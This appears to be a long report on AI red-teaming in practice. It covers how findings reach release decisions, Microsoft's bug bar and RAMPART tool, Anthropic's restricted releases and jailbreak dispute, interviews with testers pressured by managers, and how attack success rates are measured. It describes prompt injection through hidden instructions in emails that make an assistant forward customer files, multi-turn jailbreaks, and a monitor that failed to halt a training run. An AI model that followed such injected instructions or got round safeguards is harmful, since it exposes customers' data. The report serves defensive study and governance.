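Even so, the central team can attack only a small share of what Microsoft releases. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The periods overlap only partly and one operation may cover several products, but the central team almost certainly did not attack most of those releases. Customers buying a Microsoft product should therefore ask who tested it, since the company's most experienced testers may never have seen it.

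Operation counts also don't measure how thorough the testing was. In an earlier account, Microsoft gave a rare estimate of effort, saying that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks before it released its Bing chatbot in 2023. That could be only a day or two per person. The search was in addition to the usual security work and separate red-team attacks on the underlying model, GPT-4.

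Microsoft also uses outside testers. Over the past year it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight other firms and government research institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate". This explanation is fairly convincing, because a company gains little by admitting that its own team has gaps.

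The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for their own research. *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA)* (NYU, 2026) reports a gift of $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports the same amount for the University of Washington. If all 18 gifts were the same size, they totalled $450,000. The gifts are unrestricted, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they need not test anything Microsoft sells. In the second part, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations and test its products directly. This is more relevant to a customer, but Microsoft will presumably choose what the specialists may attack.

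### Where other companies put their testers

NVIDIA's red team belongs to information security, where governance, risk and compliance set the requirements. It looks for three kinds of risk to the company: technical compromise, damage to its reputation, and breaches of rules that could lead to fines. Some of its practice scenarios involve privacy. In one, staff have trained several models on a dataset that turns out to contain personal information, and a customer asks about it. The security team can't answer alone, because the answer depends on which models used the data and what the law requires. NVIDIA does not explain what triggers a test or who can overrule the team's findings.

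Salesforce assigns red-teaming to its Responsible AI & Technology team, which shapes its choice of tests. Most of its users are customers' employees with legitimate logins, so it pays particular attention to harm that occurs without an attacker. For example, a marketing manager might ask for a list of people likely to buy running shoes, and the system might select them by age and gender instead of past purchases. Security specialists could easily miss this because nobody has broken in. Salesforce also gets penetration tests from external experts through its security team's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It has hired outsiders to attack two AI systems, a coding product and a research model that handled images.

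Banks deploy AI under close supervision, but they publish less about how they red-team it. JPMorganChase's Machine Learning Center of Excellence describes a framework called Fence, which finds, tests and reduces weaknesses separately for each use of AI. Fence uses synthetic data to build safeguards for each use, according to Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) in *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation*. They report that it outperforms existing industry products on the bank's internal benchmarks, but give no figures. Fence combines finding and fixing weaknesses, whereas Microsoft assigns these tasks to different teams.

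Banks have another check, model validation, in which specialists who did not build a model assess whether it is fit for use. The trade publication Risk.net asked 13 banks about their practice and reports on its *Risk Management* page that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validate language models by default. The others, including JP Morgan and Citi, decide according to the level of risk. This is sensible if someone other than the product's owner judges the risk. Otherwise, a manager could avoid validation by understating the risk, for example by describing a claims assistant as a tool for drafting emails.

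At DBS, a Singaporean bank, the decision also depends on how much a failure would matter. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes how the bank assesses each use of AI against legal and security requirements, ethical considerations and controls on deployment. The bank tracks all its models in a central repository, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. This process combines the concerns of the three assurance functions, but it covers risk management in general, and red-teaming may be only a small part of it. The account comes from a toolkit that Singapore's central bank produced with 24 financial companies and other partners. Prudential, an insurer, also contributed a case study, so the buyer of a claims assistant would not have to rely entirely on banking examples.

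Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks suggests that practice across the industry is less orderly than in these examples. The scope of testing varies widely (*Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*), and a third of the banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. Few formally evaluate whether human reviewers catch the models' mistakes. An insurer with the same gaps would struggle to find out what its claims assistant had sent to a stranger, and could not safely assume that a claims handler would have stopped the message.

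## How findings reach the release decision

A finding makes a product safer only if someone who controls the release acts on it, and testers rarely control releases. Suppose the claims assistant goes on sale in three weeks, and the security team has sent it 200 emails, each with a repair estimate that contains hidden instructions. In three cases the assistant forwarded the customer's file to an outside address.

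### From report to decision

First, an engineer who did not find the flaw tries to reproduce it, using the email, model version and settings in the record. This catches mistakes such as a test database with the wrong permissions. Microsoft's security response centre opened more than 600 AI safety and security cases in 2025. Staff could not reproduce 4.5% of them and decided that another 28% were not vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft. Failing to reproduce a flaw in an AI system proves little, though. An attack that works 3 times in 200 will fail ten times in a row about 86% of the time, so the engineer may need hundreds of attempts before dismissing the finding.

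The security team then grades the finding on a severity scale, a fixed set of levels that define how serious a finding is and what action it requires. The company should agree on the levels before testing starts. Otherwise people will argue about what "serious" means when they already know that the answer could delay a launch.

The finding also needs an owner, and often two. The engineer who can change the mail tool owns the repair. A more senior person, who would have to answer for a leak, owns any risk that remains after the repair. Both should be named people, because a finding assigned to "the platform team" can sit in a queue until launch day.

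The engineer could train the model to ignore such instructions, which might reduce the three successes to one. A better fix is to configure the mail server so that the assistant can email only the address already on the claim. The server will block any attempt to forward the file elsewhere, even if the model follows the instructions.

After the repair, the testers attack again with the original email and with new ones. They need many attempts because, even if the repair had done nothing, there would be about a 75% chance that 20 new emails would all fail.

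Finally, someone records the residual risk. Hidden text can still make the assistant send the right customer a wrong answer, and a criminal who controls the customer's mailbox will still receive the replies. The record should state what could happen, why the company is going ahead, who accepted the risk and when the acceptance expires. The expiry date matters because a risk that looked small at 500 emails a month may not look small at 40,000. Microsoft has a similar rule for AI applications that it buys from other companies. Where the risks warrant it, teams assess likelihood and impact, add safeguards, and document the residual risk with their reasons for proceeding. Microsoft's summary of the rule mentions neither a named person nor an expiry date.

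### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft's severity scale, which it calls a bug bar, has the levels Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. In the version for AI systems, Microsoft grades a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. An injection that steals another user's data is Critical if it needs no action by the victim, and Important if the victim must click at least once. The claims assistant forwarded the file by itself, so the finding is Critical.

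The same flaw would be rated only Important if a claims handler had to press "send" each time. The lower rating makes sense if the handler reads the message, but a handler who approves 300 drafts a day may not read it.

Microsoft's staff consider how easy an attack is, but the success rate does not determine the grade. An injection that works 3 times in 200 therefore starts at the same grade as one that works 150 times. That is reasonable for an attack, because the attacker can send more emails.

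Microsoft has a separate bug bar for online services in general, where the grade depends on how sensitive the exposed data is. It puts customer data and payment data in the highest of four sensitivity classes. It rates a missing access control that exposes another customer's sensitive data as Critical, and a bypass of certain logs as Important.

A company that copies these scales will have to add to them. Microsoft publishes them for sorting reported flaws and promises to prioritize Critical and Important ones, but does not state that a product with a Critical finding cannot ship. Harmful content, including unequal treatment of different groups, is either in scope or out of scope and gets no severity level. The compliance team would find no grade for a missed complaint deadline, or for the claims assistant giving vaguer answers to people with foreign names. The levels should also determine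 which staff get involved. Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues*, a guide for engineers, includes threats that require privacy and legal staff among its examples of Critical problems.

### Turning findings into permanent tests

An engineer who adds a feature may unknowingly remove a restriction that a colleague added months earlier in response to a finding. RAMPART, a free tool that Microsoft released in May 2026, is meant to prevent this by turning findings into tests that run again whenever the product changes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents* reports that Microsoft had already used it internally.

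Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes how an engineer writes a short program that specifies the attack and what the product must not do. RAMPART connects to the product, carries out the attack and checks the result, including which tools the product used and what it changed. The test returns a pass or a fail, and the company can set its build system to reject any change that fails, so that every new version has to pass the test before release.

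Because a language model's behaviour varies between runs, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a threshold to the results. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. The claims assistant was safe in 197 of 200 attempts, or 98.5%, so it would easily pass even though the flaw had not been fixed. For a leak of customer files, the software company should tolerate no failures in several hundred runs. Once the mail server blocks outside addresses, even one forwarded file means that the repair is not working.

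RAMPART's most mature tests cover prompt injection through documents, emails and similar material, which suits the claims assistant. Microsoft intends the product's own engineers to write and run the tests. The engineers will probably run them more often than a central red team could, but they could also lower a threshold to get a release through, so the security team should have to approve any change to a threshold. When it announced the tool, Microsoft did not say how many findings it had converted into tests or how many changes had failed them.

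### Four possible outcomes

When a product reaches a release gate with a finding still open, the company has four choices:

- Block. The product or feature does not go out. This fits a serious harm whose cause nobody understands, or a use that no safeguard would make acceptable.
- Fix first. The release waits until a particular repair has passed its retest.
- Release with limits. The product goes out to fewer people, with fewer permissions, with human approval for some actions, or with stricter filters.
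- Accept. The product goes out as it is, and a named person takes responsibility for the risk until a stated date.

When a risk acceptance expires, its owner has to renew it with fresh evidence, pay for a repair or withdraw the feature. If the acceptance has no expiry date, the company has in effect decided never to fix the flaw. Limits on a release also need a review point. A trial with 50 users, for example, is a safeguard only if somebody must make a new decision before it grows to 5,000.

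### Who decides, and who can veto

At the software company, a sensible rule would let the product manager accept Low and Moderate findings, but require the head of the relevant assurance function to agree before an Important one is accepted. Only an executive whose bonus does not depend on the launch should be able to accept a Critical finding. Security, privacy and compliance would each have a veto within their own subject. The product manager could appeal a veto to the same executive, who could overrule it only in writing. Testers should not accept risks on the company's behalf, because they would then have a reason to defend the decision at the next test.

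The insurer also has a veto, since it can refuse to connect the assistant to its database. It should ask for the list of risks the software company has accepted. Otherwise, a manager at the software company will have accepted a risk to the insurer's customers.

Published accounts are often vague about who has authority over releases. Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly, and reviewers examine test results at release checkpoints. Teams cannot deploy AI at all for uses in "restricted" categories. But Microsoft does not explain who settles a dispute over a particular product, or whether its AI Red Team can stop a release.

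The large AI laboratories have written policies for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that 12 companies' policies include provisions on accountability and eight include conditions for halting development plans. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which a non-profit group grades AI companies, is more critical, finding that the policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who has the authority to decide. Neither comparison covers ordinary product decisions, such as whether to ship a claims assistant.

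### How many products fail Microsoft's reviews?

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. In the same period it handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases, almost a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases concerned AI that acts for its user, and nearly 30% concerned custom systems for particular customers. About a tenth of the custom systems were for financial services, so the reviewers probably saw around a dozen of those.

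In the chapters on how Microsoft develops, releases and uses AI, the company does not state how many products it refused, delayed or sent back for more work. It describes the 2,500 in one place as releases that it assessed and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance, so a reader cannot tell how many reached the market. Every product in its case studies, and in the further studies listed on its *Principles and approach* page, reached the market.

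Without that number, buyers cannot tell how much to trust a pass. Reviewers refuse almost nothing, perhaps because product teams take their advice early and fix problems before the review, or perhaps because reviewers find it hard to say no. The published counts are consistent with both explanations.

Other companies rarely describe the products they blocked either. This is understandable, because a description could help attackers or competitors and would embarrass the team. Publishing yearly totals would avoid these problems. The most useful totals would be how many reviews led to a change in the product and how many delayed a release past its planned date. A low number of outright refusals would then be less worrying.

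### Copilot Cowork and MAI-Image-1

Microsoft limited the initial release of Copilot Cowork, its office agent. In late March 2026, it made the agent available only through its Frontier programme and gathered feedback while few people were exposed to any mistakes. It made the agent generally available to customers in June.

Cowork's approval step was a second limit, but the exception for permission given in advance weakens it. An employee who tells Cowork to answer the day's emails from suppliers may have approved every reply in advance, including one that hidden text has altered. Microsoft does not report what it learned between March and June, or what would have made it postpone the general release. Microsoft released Cowork in stages, but this case gives no evidence that the company would have stopped at the first stage.

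Microsoft limited its image generator MAI-Image-1 with a more sensitive child-safety filter. Testers had noticed that the model might draw children when a user had not explicitly asked for them, and Microsoft gives the example "people jumping on a trampoline". Microsoft considered the risk minor, but judged that the possible harm to children was serious enough to justify blocking a larger number of harmless pictures.

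This is a good example of how to make such a decision, because Microsoft stated what it gave up. However, it did not publish the number of false alarms, so outsiders can't judge how much it gave up. For the successor, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 images and found a very small number that might be harmful, such as a clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low and kept the same safeguards, in effect accepting the residual risk.

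The insurer would face the same choice with a filter for suspicious mail. If the filter wrongly stopped 1% of 40,000 harmless emails a month, claims handlers would have 400 extra messages to read. Stopping theft probably justifies that extra work, but the head of claims should know about it in advance.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, the AI laboratory Anthropic decided against a general release of its Claude Mythos Preview model because it had found in testing that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Instead, it gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity.

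An early version of the model had already passed a 24-hour review before Anthropic let staff use it widely. The review, described in the system card (the safety document that accompanied the model), was the company's first of this kind and was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage internal systems.

Anthropic also has a formal process for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model changes the company's risk assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states that the policy did not require it to restrict the model. The company deserves credit for holding the model back on its own judgement, but customers cannot rely on that judgement as they could on a rule, because the company may decide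 differently next time.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and reported that they redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. This restriction might make the product useless for a security company's main purpose, though an insurer would hardly notice it.

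Anthropic released Fable 5 with a known residual risk. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards for a whole range of harmful tasks. They had not found one, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought complete prevention was probably impossible, so it aimed to make attacks slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all customers' traffic on these models for 30 days. A business customer's privacy team would need to know about this new store of the company's data.

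Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had also secretly restricted the model's use for AI research, and that it dropped the policy after researchers and developers complained. A hidden limit is a poor safeguard for a business product because the customer cannot tell a restriction from a fault.

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow bypass did not justify a recall, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block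 unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison. A model can become unavailable for almost three weeks after one disputed finding, so business customers need a way to keep working without it.

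The dispute was partly about grading, because the industry had no agreed severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposed four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion makes sense for hacking skills that an attacker could get elsewhere, but it would be a poor test for the claims assistant, which may be the only AI system that can open the insurer's files.

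### Deciding on the claims assistant

By launch week the software company has three open findings. The insurer expects to receive 40,000 queries a month.

| Finding | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Injected mail makes the assistant forward a file in 3 of 200 attempts | Critical | Release with limits |
| Another customer's data appears in 1 of 2,000 ordinary queries | Critical | Block |
| The system keeps no record of which files the assistant opens | Important | Fix first |

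The company should not simply accept the risk of the injection attack, even though the attack fails 98.5% of the time, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt has the same chance of success and nobody notices, a fraudster who sends 46 emails has an even chance of getting a file. Waiting for a model that never follows hidden instructions would also be unreasonable, since nobody knows how to build one. The company should therefore release the assistant with the mail server's restriction on addresses and require a claims handler to approve any attachment. This will take handlers some time, because the assistant can no longer send a damage report to a garage by itself. The head of claims accepts the remaining risk from hijacked mailboxes for six months.

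The data mix-up looks rarer, but it can happen without an attacker. At 1 in 2,000, it would happen about 20 times a month. That rate is based on one failure in testing, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. Limiting the release would not help much, because a trial with a tenth of the customers would still expose about two people a month. Handlers could check every reply, but at 30 seconds each that would take 333 hours a month, and they would be looking for one bad reply in 2,000.

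The insurer should block the release until its engineers find the cause of the leaks. While the cause is unknown, the next software change could make them far more common. The best argument for releasing anyway is that staff also send letters to the wrong customer. If they did so once in every 1,000 replies, the assistant would halve the number of leaks, but the insurer would have to measure the staff error rate before relying on that argument. If the engineers find that the assistant searches by surname, they can make the database refuse any record that does not match the claim, and the decision becomes "fix first".

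It would be a mistake to accept the missing log under a named person with a 90-day expiry date, although it is the easiest finding to accept because it harms nobody directly. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the standard audit log. A second logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could analyse more than 90 million security logs, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or that customers were harmed. Without any such record, the insurer might have to warn every customer after a leak.

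Fixing the log is also simple, and the retest is clear, since the tester only has to open ten files and look for ten entries. The engineers should fix the log first, even though it has the lowest grade of the three, because they need it to find out why the assistant opens the wrong customer's file. The launch will be late, but in the meantime the software company could offer the insurer a version that sorts incoming mail and has no access to customer files.

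## What the people who do the testing report

Companies' published accounts describe how a finding should travel from a tester to the person who decides on the release. Testers rarely speak in public about what actually happens, partly because of their contracts. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), one of whom founded Microsoft's AI red team and another of whom led red-teaming at OpenAI, write in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that non-disclosure agreements often make the work opaque. Most of the evidence therefore comes from anonymous interviews and from a few people who have left their companies.

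### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems by attacking them, or who worked closely with such testers. They recruited participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. Ten participants worked for technology companies, two of them as outsourced testers who attacked other firms' products. Five were university researchers, and two worked for both a university and a government body. Their average age was 26, and more than half had done this work for less than a year. The products they tested included a shopping site, a social network and a therapy chatbot.

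To analyse the answers, two researchers separately read between five and ten transcripts and attached short labels, or codes, to what people said. They settled disagreements by discussion. They produced 266 codes, which they grouped into 31 categories and then into broader themes. This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, but the themes depend on the researchers' judgement.

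Eleven participants said testing came after developers had built the product, and four said it came just before release. Microsoft, by contrast, describes repeated rounds of attack and repair. Late testing makes repairs expensive, especially if the fault is in the design. The study attributes much of the conflict between testers and managers to this.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

In a security exercise, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it. One outsourced tester recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

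Another outsourced tester's team made weather-forecasting software produce false disaster warnings with entertaining touches. Managers liked the warnings enough to consider using them to promote the product on social media. The testers also got into the system behind the software and paused its weather sensors. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix this flaw because it was in the system's architecture. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop. The tester told the interviewers, "They want the blue team to win."

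Ren and colleagues call it organisational resistance when a company refuses or delays a change that a finding requires. Testers often had little power to insist on these changes. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The two people who said managers wanted the defenders to win both worked for outside firms. They still answered to people who wanted the product to do well, even though outside testers should in theory have fewer conflicts of interest. An insurer that reads "externally red-teamed" in a brochure should ask who could have told the testers to stop.

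### Keyword lists and the regulatory minimum

Other testers had no chance to find anything so serious. One worked for a social media company whose AI commented on users' posts, and his job was to make sure it did not use certain words. Four colleagues divided the list among themselves, and their discussions did not go beyond it. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them.

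An engineer at an online retailer said her company put its shareholders first because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. It would not be the least compliant company on AI safety, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Being the safest, she explained, would have meant a worse experience for customers. The study calls this "organizational mediocracy", which means a company settles for the regulatory minimum and deals only with the worst harms, or those that a regulator might punish.

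A claims assistant could pass a test that checks its replies for forbidden words and still send a customer's bank details to a stranger, because an account number isn't one of those words.

The third pattern is organisational inertia, in which testers find little because the company's habits discourage a proper search. One participant said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for the flaws that training suggests, which are the ones the developers have already defended against. This is a disadvantage of the inside knowledge that otherwise helps an internal team. In another case, a manager told testers to skip attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers had fixed them, which a red team ought to check.

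Some accounts were more encouraging. At the company with the therapy chatbot, staff contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to see them. University researchers said they reported their findings directly to regulators, which the company testers mostly avoided doing.

### How much these interviews can establish

The study shows that such pressure exists, but not how common it is. If managers pressured testers at only one company in ten, and ten testers from different companies were interviewed, there would still be a 65% chance that at least one would describe it and a 26% chance that two or more would. The participants also recommended one another, so some of them may have described the same workplace.

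The timing figures, eleven and four, probably include the university researchers, because they add up to 15, the number of interviews left after two pilots. Academics can often test a model only after someone else has finished it, so the timing of their tests is weak evidence of how companies schedule their own.

Nobody checked what the participants said against test reports or asked their managers what happened. If the weather sensors were in live use, for example, a manager had a good reason to stop the attack. The engineer's remark about being second least compliant is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on her own employer and she had no obvious reason to invent it.

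All the interviews took place in one country. The finding about keyword lists may be the least likely to apply elsewhere, because the lists partly reflect Chinese rules on online content. Vendors elsewhere also work to launch dates, so a buyer in Europe could reasonably ask a vendor when it fixed the design, when testing began, and whether anyone cut a test short.

### Testers without a launch date

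For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to draw harmful replies from a model. Fifteen were PhD students. The researchers invited 16 people from industry, but only three agreed. The study is therefore weak evidence about companies, though companies may use the datasets.

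Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages. One of the other three had found that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions but provide them after a longer conversation that hides the purpose. Somebody trying to rob a policyholder could use the same approach with the claims assistant, asking first about a repair, then about the policy and finally about the policyholder's address.

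People who reused a dataset usually accepted its definition of harm. One of them noticed that a well-known collection of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. Participants tended to think about risks to people in general, and seldom about particular groups such as children or older adults. None had worked on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science. One participant did choose test data based on the product's purpose, and gave an insurance company as an example.

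In both studies, testers often had only a vague idea of whom they were protecting, and they often worked within limits set by someone else's list. In China, managers and regulators narrowed the work, while the dataset makers mostly narrowed it themselves, often because earlier papers had used the same data or because their field rewards new techniques. So more time and independence may not be enough to broaden the tests, and a red team for the claims assistant would still need someone who knows how policyholders write.

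Testers also differ on automation. Of 15 testers in China, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. Many of the dataset makers used AI models to judge the results because there were too many for people to read; one had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Most still trusted human judgement more than the models'.

Earlier interview studies covered responsible-AI staff, who look for harms such as unfair treatment. In Ren and colleagues' summary, Ali and colleagues (2023) found that these employees struggled to prioritise ethics when a launch was near, to quantify it for companies that value metrics, and to keep useful working relationships through reorganisations. Raising a concern could put them at personal risk. Widder and colleagues found that companies treated ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women. A company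 in China also gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit.

These studies looked at people in a different job, and their findings match the Chinese testers' accounts, which makes it more likely that launch pressure is a general problem. The two sets of findings are not fully independent, however, because Ren and colleagues used the earlier research to interpret their own interviews.

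### Should a red team question the whole project?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams start too late and focus too narrowly on the model. Their paper divides a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They want a red team to challenge decisions at every stage, with help from lawyers, managers and experts in the field where people will use the system. Tests of the model itself would continue.

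At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Many policyholders who write to the claims inbox only want to know whether their photographs have arrived. A web page behind a login could tell them, so no language model would have to read a stranger's email. A team told to attack the finished assistant is unlikely to suggest this. At retirement, the red team would ask what happens to the customer records in the assistant's logs and backups.

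Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red-teaming becomes "a performative exercise" if the company has no process for ranking the findings, fixing them and checking the repairs. They do not expect a company to remove every risk that a red team identifies.

They argue for their proposal but do not compare companies that follow it with companies that do not. The interviews in China support their account of the problem, and Ren and colleagues also recommend involving testers throughout development. But early involvement may not solve the problem. A boss who wants the defenders to win could still ignore a red team that questions the project in its first week, although accepting the objection would at least be easier then.

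### The charge of "security theater"

Security theatre is a display of protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues applied the term to AI red-teaming in 2024, after examining six public cases that included Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the DEF CON event. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six cases, but the findings never led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often published so little about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were sufficient.

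The paper also describes how a large exercise can miss important risks. Crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Inside teams might never recommend blocking a release, while outside teams might recommend it but lack the power to block it.

Feffer and colleagues object to companies and policymakers presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk, which they say comes close to security theatre. They do not call the tests themselves useless.

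They also provide the best reply to the charge. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they describe such tests as "necessary but perhaps insufficient". Even a narrow test can find a fixable fault. The windscreen email, for instance, exposed a weakness that a broad debate about AI in insurance might never have revealed, and it led the software company to restrict the assistant's database searches.

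The lack of a blocked release also proves little, because a company that repairs a flaw may have no reason to cancel the product. Feffer and colleagues also relied on public reports, in which a cancelled model is less likely to appear. In at least one clear counterexample, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The charge is fairer against sales documents that mention red-teaming but give no results.

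### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

The employee in that headline is David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. During three and a half years at the company, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. A software company that builds a claims assistant on an OpenAI model would depend on such reports.

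In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), an NPR interview, Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". He described his former colleagues as clever and hard-working, but said "the company sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

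新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long Chinese summary of the essay, includes his account of a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Only this last point addresses the complaint about pace, and customers have no way to check it.

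Another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), describes how some critics responded that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know, but any shares Robinson still held would have given him a reason to keep quiet. His testimony carries more weight than an anonymous interview because he gave his name, held a senior position and described events that OpenAI could dispute. It is still one person's view of one laboratory, and it concerns the most powerful models more than everyday business products.

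In the same week, news emerged that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, agreed that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information was involved. Without that explanation, employees cannot easily tell which concerns they may discuss outside the company, and some will probably say nothing until they leave.

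## How far a red-team result can be trusted as a measurement

Red teams often report a number along with their findings, usually the attack success rate. This is the share of attempted attacks that a person or a program judged to have succeeded under stated test conditions. When the claims assistant forwarded a customer's file in 3 of 200 attempts, its attack success rate was 1.5%.

The same log can produce different success rates, depending on whether emails or goals are counted. Suppose the testers had pursued 20 goals, such as stealing an address or redirecting a payment, and had sent ten emails for each. If they succeeded three times, each time at a different goal, the vendor could truthfully advertise a rate of 1.5% (three of 200 emails) and a critic could quote 15% (three of 20 goals). To interpret either figure, the insurer needs to know which attacks the testers used, how many tries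 they had at each goal, and how they decided that an attack had worked.

The gap can be much wider in practice. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to attack language models on a practice website run by the security company Dreadnode. Just under 2% of the attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they took on because most of them kept trying.

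### When two rates can be compared

Companies and researchers use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), all of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the evidence often does not support such claims. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison.

They call the first condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. It makes no sense, for example, to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after the old one. The second condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure what it is supposed to measure.

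Their main example of incoherence is an earlier study that tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a Meta language model. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the established one. It made 392 tries at each harmful request with its own method, collecting eight responses under each of 49 settings, and counted the request as a success if the most promising response was harmful. It generated only one response per request with the established method.

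The number of tries alone could produce a gap of that size. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries, 39.5% in 50 and about 98% in 392 (1 − 0.99^392). An attack that almost always fails can therefore have a reported success rate close to 100% if it is measured over many tries. That is the relevant rate for an insurer whose inbox accepts 392 emails from the same fraudster, but it isn't comparable to a single-try rate.

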